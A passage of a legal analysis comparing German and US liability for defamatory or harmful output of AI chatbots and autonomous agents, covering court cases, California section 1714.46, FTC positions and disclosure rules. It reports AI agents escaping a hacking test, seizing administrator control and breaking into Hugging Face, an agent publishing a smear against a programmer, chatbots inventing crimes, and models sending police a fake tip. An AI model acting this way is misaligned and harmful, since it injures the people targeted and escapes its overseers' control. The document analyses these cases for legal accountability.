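The second German case concerns AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. In January 2026, a search for a Munich publisher's name and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced an overview that began with "Yes". It said the publisher was known for dubious business practices, lured customers into subscriptions and often changed its name. Google's system had confused the publisher with other companies, and one of its sources, a law firm's warning, did not mention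 the publisher.

Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. German courts hold a search engine liable for what it links to only if it ignores notice of an obvious violation. The Munich Regional Court refused to apply that rule in its judgment of 28 May (LG München I, 2026). The overview had answered the question in its own words and asserted connections that none of the linked pages made. For that reason, and because only Google controls the algorithms, the judges treated the overview as Google's own statement. They added that the publisher could not sue the websites for a claim the websites had never made.

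Google's lawyers also said that users know they have to check AI answers against the links. The judges replied that users' ability to check a false statement does not excuse whoever made it, and that the overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every one.

The court barred Google from repeating eight claims about the publisher and seven about its subsidiary. It set the same maximum penalties as in Hamburg and did not limit the ban to Germany. It rejected two requests, one of which concerned a statement that did not appear in the overview but that readers might have inferred. The judges said they could ban an implied claim only if it was factual and the text compelled readers to infer it. Even a Munich court might therefore decline to ban an agent from asking why nobody has seen the charity's accounts.

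Google announced an appeal on 12 June (Reuters, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, 2026), and there appears to be no decision on it yet. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, lists similar rulings from Frankfurt and Hamm and sees the German courts converging. Vetrugno may be too confident, because the law firm SKW Schwarz compared the Munich judgment with another recent German decision and found that the two courts had taken different approaches. The Hamm case may go to the Federal Court of Justice, which could settle the question.

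### Why a German injunction does not depend on fault

Section 1004 of the German Civil Code lets owners stop others from interfering with their property, and courts also apply it, by analogy, to reputations. A homeowner can make a neighbour stop draining water onto their land without proving that the neighbour was careless. Likewise, the publisher had to show only that Google had caused the interference with its reputation and might do so again.

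Google changed the overview before the judgment. The court still saw a risk of repetition, because Google's algorithms might produce the claims again and Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if they did. A campaign that deletes its agent's post could face an injunction for the same reason.

The Munich judges asked how a reasonable and unbiased audience would understand the words, regardless of what the speaker intended. A campaign may therefore face an injunction even if its post also has an innocent reading. The judges banned one of the claims because of a damaging reading that they considered not at all far-fetched. Under the Federal Constitutional Court's Stolpe decision of 2005, a speaker whose words are ambiguous can avoid an injunction by making the innocent meaning clear, so a campaign would have to clarify the post as well as deny the smear.

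Attributing the claims to an algorithm even weakened Google's defence. German law strongly protects opinions, and some of the claims were opinions, but the judges gave that protection less weight because an algorithm had produced them and they did not express anyone's conviction. A campaign that says "the AI came up with it" might weaken its free speech defence in the same way.

Damages, however, generally require at least negligence. So does a fine for breaching the injunction, although a company that has received a court order can hardly claim it was unaware of it.

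The Munich judges also considered whether a company should have to check an overview only after someone complains. They did not need to decide this, because the publisher had complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not handle the complaint at that email address and pointed to an online form. The publisher used the form, and three weeks later Google asked for more information. Meanwhile, a search on 10 February produced much the same claims. If a higher court makes liability depend on a complaint, companies will have a reason to make complaining difficult.

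### Walters v. OpenAI

By contrast, the leading American decision so far favoured the AI company. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost on 19 May 2025, before any trial.

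*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the court's reasoning at length. The judge first found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken ChatGPT's answer as fact. Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings about mistakes, and he knew that ChatGPT sometimes made things up and that the lawsuit was newer than the model's information. He established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

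Walters also failed to prove fault. To show negligence, he needed evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he offered none. He argued that releasing a system known to invent facts was negligent in itself. The judge answered that this would impose strict liability, making OpenAI liable for every error no matter how careful the company was.

Because Walters was a public figure, the judge also considered actual malice, meaning knowledge of falsehood or reckless disregard for the truth. Walters cited the warnings as evidence of it. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* quotes his filing, which said it was hard to imagine a defendant showing "more awareness that it was circulating false information". But knowing that a system makes mistakes does not mean knowing that a particular answer is wrong, and the judge found no evidence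 that anyone at OpenAI could have known that Riehl's answer would probably be false. An expert whom Walters did not rebut had also testified that OpenAI worked hard to reduce errors.

Finally, Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage. Goldman therefore thinks the case was too weak to learn much from, but he points out that suits like this one are pointless if warnings are enough to prevent liability.

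The Georgia and Munich courts treated warnings differently partly because the facts differed. Riehl was one sceptical reader who had seen several warnings, while the Munich judges found no sign of unreliability in the overview itself. A label such as "automated, may contain errors" on the campaign agent's profile would help the campaign more in Georgia than in Munich, but voters who see one reply in a thread may never look at the profile.

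### Robby Starbuck's suits against Meta and Google

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over its AI's statements that he took part in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. According to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*, Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him to advise on political bias in its chatbot. The settlement set no precedent, and by that October no US court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot.

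Starbuck sued Google that same October. His complaint lists 22 statements Google's AI made between 14 August and 17 October 2025, including claims that he had sexually assaulted women, had a criminal record and had shot a man in the leg. Google doesn't contend that any of them is true. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* reports that a Google spokesperson said most of the allegations concerned errors by an older chatbot, Bard, which Google had dealt with in 2023, and that "if you're creative enough", you can get a chatbot to say something misleading. Errors dealt with in 2023 do not explain 22 statements from 2025. Someone could have prompted the AI to make the accusations, and the full conversations would show whether that happened.

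On 24 July 2026, Delaware judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. She distinguished it from Walters's suit partly because Starbuck says he warned Google first. He had complained publicly about Bard in December 2023. A Google employee wrote to him that day, but in February 2024 she told him she had been unable to help and had resigned. His letters reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and the first of the 22 statements came two days after the second letter.

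Starbuck also relies on the chatbot's own statements that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately engineered it to damage people its executives disagreed with. Adams let both claims stand, because in Delaware a complaint needs only to describe something possible. The statements would be poor evidence at a trial, since a chatbot can make up claims about itself as easily as it can make up a criminal conviction. Google's logs could confirm or refute the number of users. The alleged bias would be easy to test by asking the chatbot the same questions about left-wing activists. If it also said that Google had designed it to harm them, its statement to Starbuck would be worthless as evidence of bias.

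The ruling did not decide whether Google is liable. Google had agreed, for the purposes of its motion, that an AI's output can be defamatory, and Adams put off deciding the effect of Google's warnings until there was evidence about who had seen them. In an American federal court, where a complaint must be plausible and not merely possible, Starbuck's complaint might have been dismissed.

### How a fault requirement can reward not reading

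Actual malice depends on what somebody believed about a statement. Adams explains that when the defendant is an organisation, the plaintiff must "bring home" that state of mind to the people responsible for publishing the statement. A human writer is an obvious candidate, but if an agent posts without review, there may be no such person, because nobody at the campaign had any belief about the statement.

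Suppose two campaigns use the same agent, and it posts the same false claim about the charity for both. In the first campaign, an aide reads the draft and tells her boss that it looks doubtful, but the boss tells her to leave it in. In the second, nobody reads the draft. The first campaign has probably shown reckless disregard for the truth, and the aide can testify to it. The second may have a complete defence against the rival, who is a public figure.

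In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the US Supreme Court held that recklessness requires the speaker to have actually had serious doubts about the statement. It acknowledged the objection that such a test "puts a premium on ignorance", but kept the test because fear of lawsuits might otherwise stop people from criticising officials.

A campaign's failure to read its agent's replies is only weak evidence of a plan. At a minute each, five hundred replies would take more than eight hours to check, and a small campaign may not have the staff. But a campaign that wants no smears benefits from reading the replies, since it can delete any smears it finds. The evidence would be stronger if the campaign approved every post by its interns but exempted the agent, or if it stopped reviewing the agent's posts just after the first smear.

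### Negligence in setting up the agent

A private person suing over a false statement can usually win damages by proving negligence, so a court can examine how the campaign set up the agent even if nobody on the campaign saw the post. The court can consider whether anyone tested the prompt, whether the agent could name real people without approval, and whether anyone checked a sample of its output.

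An aide could check 50 of the agent's replies, chosen at random, in less than an hour. If 5 per cent of all its replies contain a falsehood, roughly the starting rate in El and Zou's experiment, she has a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one, provided she recognises falsehoods when she sees them. Walters lost on negligence partly because he had no evidence of this sort about what a careful publisher would do.

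The rival candidate cannot win by proving only negligence, but the charity might, since it may not be a public figure. A campaign that stays ignorant to protect itself from the rival's claim could still owe the charity damages.

### Recklessness after a complaint

Once somebody tells the campaign that a claim is false, it can plead ignorance much less convincingly. According to Adams, Starbuck might prove that his letters identified the false statements and reached the people responsible, and that they could have acted but let the AI go on repeating them, which would be evidence of actual malice.

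A complaint is weaker evidence about the first post. American courts generally consider what the speaker knew at the time of publication, so a letter that arrives on Monday cannot show that the campaign knew on Saturday that the post was false. A refusal to retract can suggest what the campaign believed earlier, as Adams notes, but some people refuse out of stubbornness or on a lawyer's advice.

The campaign can also dispute whether the complaint reached the right person. Google argued that Starbuck's letters to its legal department did not show that the people responsible for its AI knew anything. Adams would not assume at this stage that the legal department was not responsible for the AI. If a rival objects only by replying to the agent, the agent might answer the complaint without telling a human. An instruction from the campaign to forward complaints about accuracy would be good evidence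 that the campaign wanted to know about them.

### Wilful blindness

In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying, so he found no problem. The company was liable only if it knew that the fryer infringed a patent. The US Supreme Court held that wilful blindness counts as knowledge if the defendant believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Merely ignoring a known risk is not enough.

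Ordering the agent not to report its posts could be a deliberate step. The belief is harder to prove. Knowing that the agent is wrong 5 per cent of the time is not enough, because any one reply is still very likely to be true. It would be different if staff had seen the agent make up a theft in a trial run and then asked not to see any more drafts.

Defamation law has a doctrine similar to the one in *Global-Tech*, a patent case. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), a newspaper published an accusation against a candidate for judge without interviewing a key witness or listening to a tape that would have helped test the story. The Supreme Court said that failing to investigate does not prove actual malice by itself, but that "purposeful avoidance of the truth" can. A jury could conclude that the newspaper did not listen to the tape because it feared what was on it.

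### Threats and Counterman v. Colorado

An agent told to win arguments may also threaten people. Billy Counterman sent a singer hundreds of Facebook messages, and a Colorado court convicted him because a reasonable person would have found them threatening. In 2023 the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction. It held that the state must prove the speaker was at least reckless, meaning that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as threats of violence.

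Counterman wrote his messages himself, so the Court did not have to consider a sender who never saw them. If prosecutors must show that the campaign was aware of the risk in a particular message, the campaign can protect itself completely by not reading its agent's messages. If they need only show that the campaign knew its agent was prone to threats and left it running, a record of earlier threats could be enough. The second interpretation makes more sense for an agent, because the campaign's only real decision was whether to let it go on posting. It also fits recklessness better than it fits actual malice, since a 5 per cent risk of a death threat may well be "substantial", while a 5 per cent risk of error does not make a statement probably false.

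### The campaign in both countries

The table below assumes that the claim about the charity is false and harmful, that the rival or charity can prove the claim appeared, and that a German court would treat the agent's posts as the campaign's own.

| What happened at the campaign | Could the rival get a German injunction? | Could the rival win US damages? | Could the charity, as a private plaintiff, win US damages? |
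|---|---|---|---|
| Staff knew the claim was false and wanted it posted | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody tested the agent or read its replies | Yes | Probably not | Probably |
| Staff tested it and checked samples, but missed this reply | Yes | No | Probably not |
| The agent repeated the claim after staff received a complaint | Yes | Possibly | Probably |

In Germany, a rival smeared by a campaign's chatbot can get an injunction without the prompt or the logs. The campaign therefore gains little by denying that it wanted the smear, but the court may never find out whether it did. The court would issue the same order against a careful campaign as against a malicious one. An injunction after the election does little for the rival, who would have to prove fault to get damages.

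An American suit is more likely to uncover the truth, because the rival has to prove what the campaign's staff knew and can demand their messages if the case survives a motion to dismiss. Starbuck's suit against Google has reached that stage, and the company's internal response to his letters should be more informative than anything its chatbot told him. But a campaign that avoided creating such messages may have nothing to hand over.

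### MJ Rathbun's operator

Scott Shambaugh, the programmer whom MJ Rathbun attacked, would probably count as a private person in an American court. The attack made him better known, but the Supreme Court held in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) that defendants cannot create their own defence by making their victim famous. He could therefore rely on negligence. He would have to base his claim on the article's invented details, because calling his project a "little fiefdom" is an opinion, and show that those details damaged him. He would also need evidence of how a careful person runs such an agent, for instance by approving any post that names someone.

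The operator's message "you respond, dont ask me" looks like the deliberate step in *Global-Tech*, but nothing public shows that, before the article, the operator believed the agent was likely to publish falsehoods about people. The message would be much more damaging if the agent had already reported publishing such falsehoods.

The six days the operator left the agent running would matter more in Germany than in the United States. Under the Hamburg court's reasoning, the operator might be responsible from the start as the person running the accounts, although readers of a blog signed by an AI may not think any human has adopted its words. Even if a court treated the operator only as someone who helped cause the harm, the operator would have to act on a clear violation once they knew of it. In an American suit, those days would be weak evidence of what the operator knew when the article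 appeared.

Shambaugh would first need the operator's name. American plaintiffs can sue an unknown person and ask a court to order an internet company to identify the person, but courts also protect anonymous speakers. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), Delaware's highest court required a politician to produce evidence for his claim before he could unmask an anonymous critic. He did not need evidence of actual malice at that stage, because it is hard to prove what a speaker knew without knowing who the speaker is. Under that rule, Shambaugh could learn the operator's name without first disproving the claim that the agent had acted alone.

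## California's ban on blaming an autonomous AI

If Shambaugh learned the operator's name and sued in California, the operator could not use the defence that the agent had acted alone. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which began as Assembly Bill 316, has barred that defence in civil suits since 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. For such a defendant, "it shall not be a defense, and the defendant may not assert" that the AI autonomously caused the harm.

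In the charity example, the campaign used the agent, another company developed the model, and any consultancy that adapted the model for political work modified it. None of them could tell a court that the machine alone was to blame. Calling the agent a simple chatbot would not exempt the campaign from the ban, because the definition of AI covers systems with varying levels of autonomy, provided they infer from their input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments.

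The ban applies only to defendants in civil cases, so it doesn't help prosecutors. It also restricts only what defendants argue in court, so a campaign can still blame the AI in statements to reporters.

Defendants keep every other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and can still show that someone else was at fault. The campaign could argue that a prankster planted the smear in a document the agent read, or that the developer sold the campaign a defective model. The fault must belong to another "person or entity", which presumably excludes the AI. Excluding the AI could hurt some plaintiffs, because Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors sometimes shifted its share of the blame to the victim.

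### Supporters, opponents and a late amendment

Assemblywoman Maggy Krell introduced the bill, and the Assembly passed it by 70 votes to 1. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis for a June hearing, acknowledges that no defendant was known to have won with the argument. Its only example of an attempt is the Air Canada case, for which it quotes a BBC article that attributes the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline. Rivers wrote that phrase, so California may have banned a defence that nobody had yet clearly made.

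The bill's sponsors, the Children's Advocacy Institute and the Organization for Social Media Safety, did not want to wait decades for courts to reject the argument. Labour unions and consumer lawyers supported them. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce accepted the bill's aim but opposed the bill. They feared that judges would read it as excluding all evidence about an AI system, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

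The September 2025 amendments seem to have met that objection. The April version, as the committee summarised it, contained only the ban, while the enacted law explicitly protects all three kinds of evidence. The drafting is a little odd, because plaintiffs usually have to prove causation and foreseeability, while defendants have to prove an affirmative defence. This probably makes little difference in practice, since the committee had already said that plaintiffs would still have to establish every element of their case and that defendants could rebut it.

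The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, wrote that the bill "does not in any way limit the plaintiff's burden of proof". In the charity example, the rival is a public figure, so he has to prove actual malice. Section 1714.46 still lets the campaign reply that nobody there knew the claim was false, because the campaign would be denying something he must prove.

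But to support that denial, the campaign has to say that the agent wrote the reply and no person read it, which comes close to the assertion the law forbids. A judge would probably admit the testimony as evidence of what the staff knew, but stop the campaign's lawyer from arguing that the agent is therefore responsible. The law is more useful to the charity if the charity sues for negligence as a private plaintiff.

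### "We could not have foreseen it"

A campaign that cannot say "the AI did it by itself" can still say that nobody could have expected the AI to do it. This excuse is fair when a careful campaign tested the agent, checked samples of its replies and still suffered a bizarre failure. Denying everyone this excuse would come close to strict liability. But a campaign that did no testing can make the same argument by pointing to how unpredictable language models are.

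Whether the excuse works depends largely on how specifically the court describes the harm. Suppose one in 1,000 of the agent's replies falsely accuses somebody of a crime, and one in 100,000 falsely accuses this rival's charity of pocketing donations. Over 500 replies, the chance of at least one false accusation of a crime is 39 per cent, but the chance of one about the charity is only 0.5 per cent. The campaign's lawyer will therefore argue for the narrow description, while the charity's lawyer will want the harm to cover any false accusation.

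Negligence law generally uses the broad description, since a defendant need only have been able to foresee the general kind of harm. An operator who told an agent to win arguments therefore could not revive the barred defence by calling the harm unforeseeable, because false accusations are an obvious risk. An operator might be able to revive it for behaviour that nobody has seen before. Until users caught Grok 4 searching for Musk's opinions, an operator might reasonably not have expected an agent to do that, but this would be hard to argue now.

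Foreseeability also depends on what a reasonable operator would have expected, so a campaign gains nothing by refusing to read its agent's posts. A campaign that claims it was surprised also gives the other side reason to demand records of its test runs and early drafts of the prompt. If it had seen the smear in testing, it would be unwise to raise the defence. But a campaign might also avoid the defence because its testing was careless, so failing to raise it is weak evidence that the campaign wanted the smear.

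### The Hugging Face lawsuits

Section 1714.46 has already come up in a lawsuit over hacking. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September, alleging that the company broke a California computer crime law that forbids knowingly accessing a system without permission. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint cites the section to preempt the argument that the agents, not OpenAI, did the hacking.

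Besides relying on section 1714.46, LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST needs an allegation like this because the computer crime law requires knowledge, and section 1714.46 does not establish it.

The complaint also alleges that the agents acted knowingly, and quotes one describing the plan as "clearly infrastructure hacking". A human employee's knowledge would usually count as the company's, but a court that sees an AI agent as a tool, as DeMott does, might not accept that the agent knows anything. Section 1714.46 does not settle whether an AI agent can have knowledge that counts as the company's.

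OpenAI had no obvious reason to break into Hugging Face, so the dispute is more likely to be about whether its staff were careless or chose to ignore what the agents were doing. According to the complaint, the agents seized administrator control of an internal software tool on 26 June, and OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents attacked Hugging Face on 10 and 11 July. Staff messages from 5 to 7 July would show whether anyone understood what the agents had done before the tests restarted.

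OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" and the break-in "a serious incident". It does not blame the agents in that reply, and the ban would have no effect on the case if OpenAI never wanted to use that defence. OpenAI might also argue that the section does not apply, because it concerns harm to the plaintiff and LASST was not the one hacked. LASST says its injury was the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators, civil society groups and the public.

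California's attorney general has also sued OpenAI over the attack, under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. This responds in advance to any defense that OpenAI could not have foreseen the attack.

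The state also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Missing the signs would be negligence, while ignoring them would be closer to recklessness. OpenAI says it learned of the problem only when Hugging Face reported the attack. It has also told the attorney general that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Those incidents make the attack look foreseeable only if enough of them were discovered before July.

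### The Federal Trade Commission and the writing tool Rytr

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, has taken a position similar to California's without asking for a new law. At a Reuters event on 25 September, he said that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, Ferguson also criticised companies for describing agents as if they were people, which he saw as an attempt to avoid liability.

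Ferguson's comparison works best when the tool does exactly what it is told, as when campaign staff dictate the smear. It is less helpful when staff tell the agent to win arguments and the agent invents a theft.

He also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will need logs of who authorised a task, what the agent was allowed to do and what limits applied. Anyone with such logs could answer many of the questions about the charity post, but Ferguson's remark does not require anyone to keep them. The FTC also mainly polices business, so it is better placed to pursue a company's sales agent than a campaign's political one.

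Ferguson has been more lenient towards companies whose tools other people misuse. The FTC, under its previous chair, Lina Khan, obtained a consent order against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool that could generate fake consumer reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented in 2024, arguing that the law required proof of substantial injury and that the agency should not punish a developer because customers might use a general-purpose tool to deceive. By the end of 2025, with Ferguson in charge, the FTC had vacated the order.

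His two positions are compatible because both hold whoever directs the tool responsible. They also explain how the FTC could drop the Rytr order and then investigate OpenAI, which was running its own agents when they attacked Hugging Face. But a firm that sold campaigns an agent with a slider from "polite" to "effective" could cite the Rytr decision and say that its customers chose the setting. The firm could also blame its customers in a California suit, but as a developer it could not blame the agent.

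### Hacking laws that require intent

The White House also prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate". On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent the police a fake tip during testing, the White House's Super Intelligence Force warned AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) contrasts these statements with legal experts' doubts. One of the experts, law professor Gabriel Weil, warned that an agent might do something a person could be prosecuted for, and that current law might hold nobody responsible.

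The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. When an AI agent breaks in by itself, prosecutors may find no person who intended it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, had described this problem to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. He thought that claims for negligence, defective products or unfair business practices might succeed under existing law, but he expected "a lot of confusing case law" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

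An intent requirement protects people whose agents cause harm by accident, but it can also protect people who arrange for deliberate harm to look accidental. Federal law already punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves, so a campaign manager who tells an agent to steal a rival's donor list gains no legal protection by using a machine. But if the manager says only "find out who funds him", and the agent breaks into the rival's computers, prosecutors have to prove that the manager wanted a break-in. Evidence that the manager had given the agent hacking tools, or had repeated the request after seeing it break into something, would help them.

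Ohm urged Congress to consider strict liability when an agent causes death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Liability for those harms would no longer depend on whether anyone intended them. His proposal would not cover the theft of a donor list or a false claim about a charity.

Two bills in Congress would handle this differently. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). According to Stanciuc, it would judge developers on whether they put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, which resembles a negligence test. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable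 care. Hawley's call for new rules puts him at odds with the White House and much of his own party (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*), so his bill may not get far.

The Hawley-Murphy bill concerns hacking, so it would not help the smeared rival. Trahan's draft targets developers, and a campaign could use it to direct the rival's lawyers towards the company that trained the model. Congress could not extend strict liability to false political statements, because the Constitution requires some fault in defamation cases about public matters. Someone smeared by a campaign's agent would still need evidence of what the staff knew or should have checked.

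## Disclosure and attribution rules tested on the cases

The law could require principals to create some of that evidence before anyone sues. A disclosure rule requires someone to tell the audience a fact, such as that a speaker is a machine. An attribution rule determines whose statement a post is, or makes the principal traceable. The main options are to label machines, disclose how companies steer them, make their owners traceable and store records.

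### Labels on machines

Since July 2019, California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* has forbidden using a bot to mislead someone in the state about its artificial identity. The ban applies only if the purpose is to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the message in order to make a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses that the account is a bot is not liable under it.

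A newer California law does not require intent but covers much less. The governor signed it on 28 September, and GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the text. The law forbids large businesses to present a customer service chatbot as a human. Only public prosecutors can enforce it, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, imposes broader duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed more time for a separate duty in that article, to mark generated content so that software can detect it, but did not propose to delay the two duties in the table.

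| Rule | Who has to disclose | When | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California bot law | Anyone who uses a bot online | When they would otherwise be deceiving people to make a sale or influence a vote | July 2019 |
| California AB 1609 | Businesses with more than $500 million in yearly US revenue | When a reasonable customer would probably take the chatbot for a human | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Companies that supply AI systems | When the system talks directly to people, unless it is obviously a machine | August 2026 |
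| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Organisations that use AI systems | When AI-written text informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility | August 2026 |

None of these rules would have changed the Grok case, because readers knew that Grok was a chatbot. But they could not tell which posts on its account came from xAI's staff. A rule requiring companies to sign what humans write on a bot's account would have helped, and would have stopped xAI from later treating an apology as machine output.

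MJ Rathbun's blog and GitHub account also belonged openly to an AI. California's bot law would not have applied even if the accounts had hidden this, because the agent was neither selling anything nor trying to influence a vote. Article 50(4) exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, which might cover an operator running "a kind of social experiment".

California's legislators had cases like the campaign agent in mind when they wrote the bot law. Suppose the agent poses as a local voter while posting the smear about the charity. To prove a violation, a prosecutor would have to show that the campaign meant to hide that the poster was a machine and knew it was deceiving voters about the content. If nobody at the campaign read the replies, that knowledge is hard to prove, as actual malice is. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have amended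 the law, but it stalled in committee in August 2025, and the two-year session ended a year later.

A campaign can avoid the question by labelling the account as AI-run. But the label can also help the campaign deny authorship later, because voters have already been told that a machine writes the posts when the campaign says that the machine made up the theft. Most people who apply such a label do so in good faith, so the label is almost no evidence of intent.

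Article 50(4) avoids part of this problem by giving organisations a choice. If a campaign's replies count as informing the public, the campaign must either label them or have a person review them and accept editorial responsibility. A campaign that omits the label therefore cannot later say that nobody read the post without admitting a violation, but one that uses the label still has that excuse. Lawmakers could remove it by requiring the label to name whoever runs the account and to state that they answer for its posts, which goes further than any of the four rules in the table.

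### Disclosure of steering

Voters might learn more from knowing how a principal steers an agent than from knowing that it is a machine. The most prominent American proposal on steering is the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The commission released it on 1 July after a 2-0 vote and took comments until 31 July, but does not seem to have issued a final version. President Trump had ordered the statement in December 2025, mainly to challenge state laws that he believed forced companies to alter truthful answers. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) notes that the statement would create no new legal duties, since it only explains how the FTC intends to apply the existing ban on deceptive business practices.

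The FTC reasons that AI companies have told customers, in advertising and by implication, that their systems try to give the best answer they can. A company that deliberately steers its system towards another objective without disclosing it may therefore be deceiving them. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) lists the FTC's examples, which include changing answers to promote an ideology or in response to political or public pressure. A company can protect itself by disclosing the objective, but disclosing it in the terms of service is not enough. The further the steering departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure must be.

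The February 2025 instruction that shielded Musk from criticism fits this theory well, because xAI advertises Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers". Musk's promise to "fix that by morning", after Grok gave an answer he disliked, also fits. He made the promise publicly on X, but a single post is hardly a prominent and persistent disclosure to Grok's users.

The FTC excludes hallucinations, meaning errors that come from the technology's limits. This is sensible because a company cannot disclose mistakes it has not foreseen, but it also gives companies a reason to describe steering as malfunction. The antisemitic posts of July 2025 would be hard to classify. By xAI's account, they came from retired instructions that somebody had written, so they were not hallucinations in the usual sense, but they were not deliberate steering either.

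The statement would not cover MJ Rathbun, whose operator sold no product and advertised nothing. It would not cover the campaign either, although it might apply to a firm that sold campaigns an "objective" agent it had secretly trained to favour one party.

### Objections to the FTC's proposal

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three groups that campaign on free expression and digital rights, asked the FTC to withdraw the statement. They argue that a language model has no neutral setting a company could restore, because a model is barely usable before it is trained on human preferences, and that training requires somebody to choose which answers are better. The groups consider these choices protected expression, as the Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) for social media companies' choices about what to display. They ask readers to imagine a federal agency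 telling newspapers to become more accurate or print a disclaimer about their ideology.

They also object to the disclaimer itself. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information". A company forced to announce that it puts ideology before accuracy may sincerely dispute that statement. The groups also think the FTC has taken sides, because its examples of distortion are "so-called 'equity'" and attempts to correct "historical injustices". A later commission could use the same power against a model's answers on vaccines or the climate.

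The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, also objects to "algorithmic speech policing" in its *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026). It shares the FTC's worry about conflicting state laws and cites a count of more than 1,800 pending AI bills. It wants the agency to deal with state laws that burden interstate commerce but leave the content of AI answers alone. The three digital rights groups disagree with R Street about the states, arguing that a policy statement cannot override any state law.

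The neutrality objection is strong against a general standard of accuracy but weaker against a case about one broken promise. The groups themselves accept that the FTC may pursue false claims about what a product does, and the agency has done so against the sellers of an AI "lawyer" and an AI weapons scanner. If xAI sells Grok as truth-seeking and tells it to ignore criticism of Musk, the FTC can compare the advertisement with the instruction without deciding who spreads misinformation.

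The free speech defence also makes it harder for a company to deny authorship. To claim that its steering of Grok is protected expression, xAI has to accept that the steering is its own. It could still say that it chose Grok's personality but never intended a particular reply, but it could no longer suggest that Grok's politics developed without xAI's influence.

### Publishing the instructions

The three groups suggest that Congress or the states could require companies to publish the system prompts of commercial AI models. They think this might survive a constitutional challenge, because the text already exists and releasing it doesn't require anyone to profess a belief. They cite *Who Controls the Conversation?*, in which 89 per cent of participants supported some disclosure of system prompts. The Trump administration's 2025 order on "woke AI" applies the idea more narrowly, letting companies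 that sell models to the government meet one of its requirements by disclosing the system prompt.

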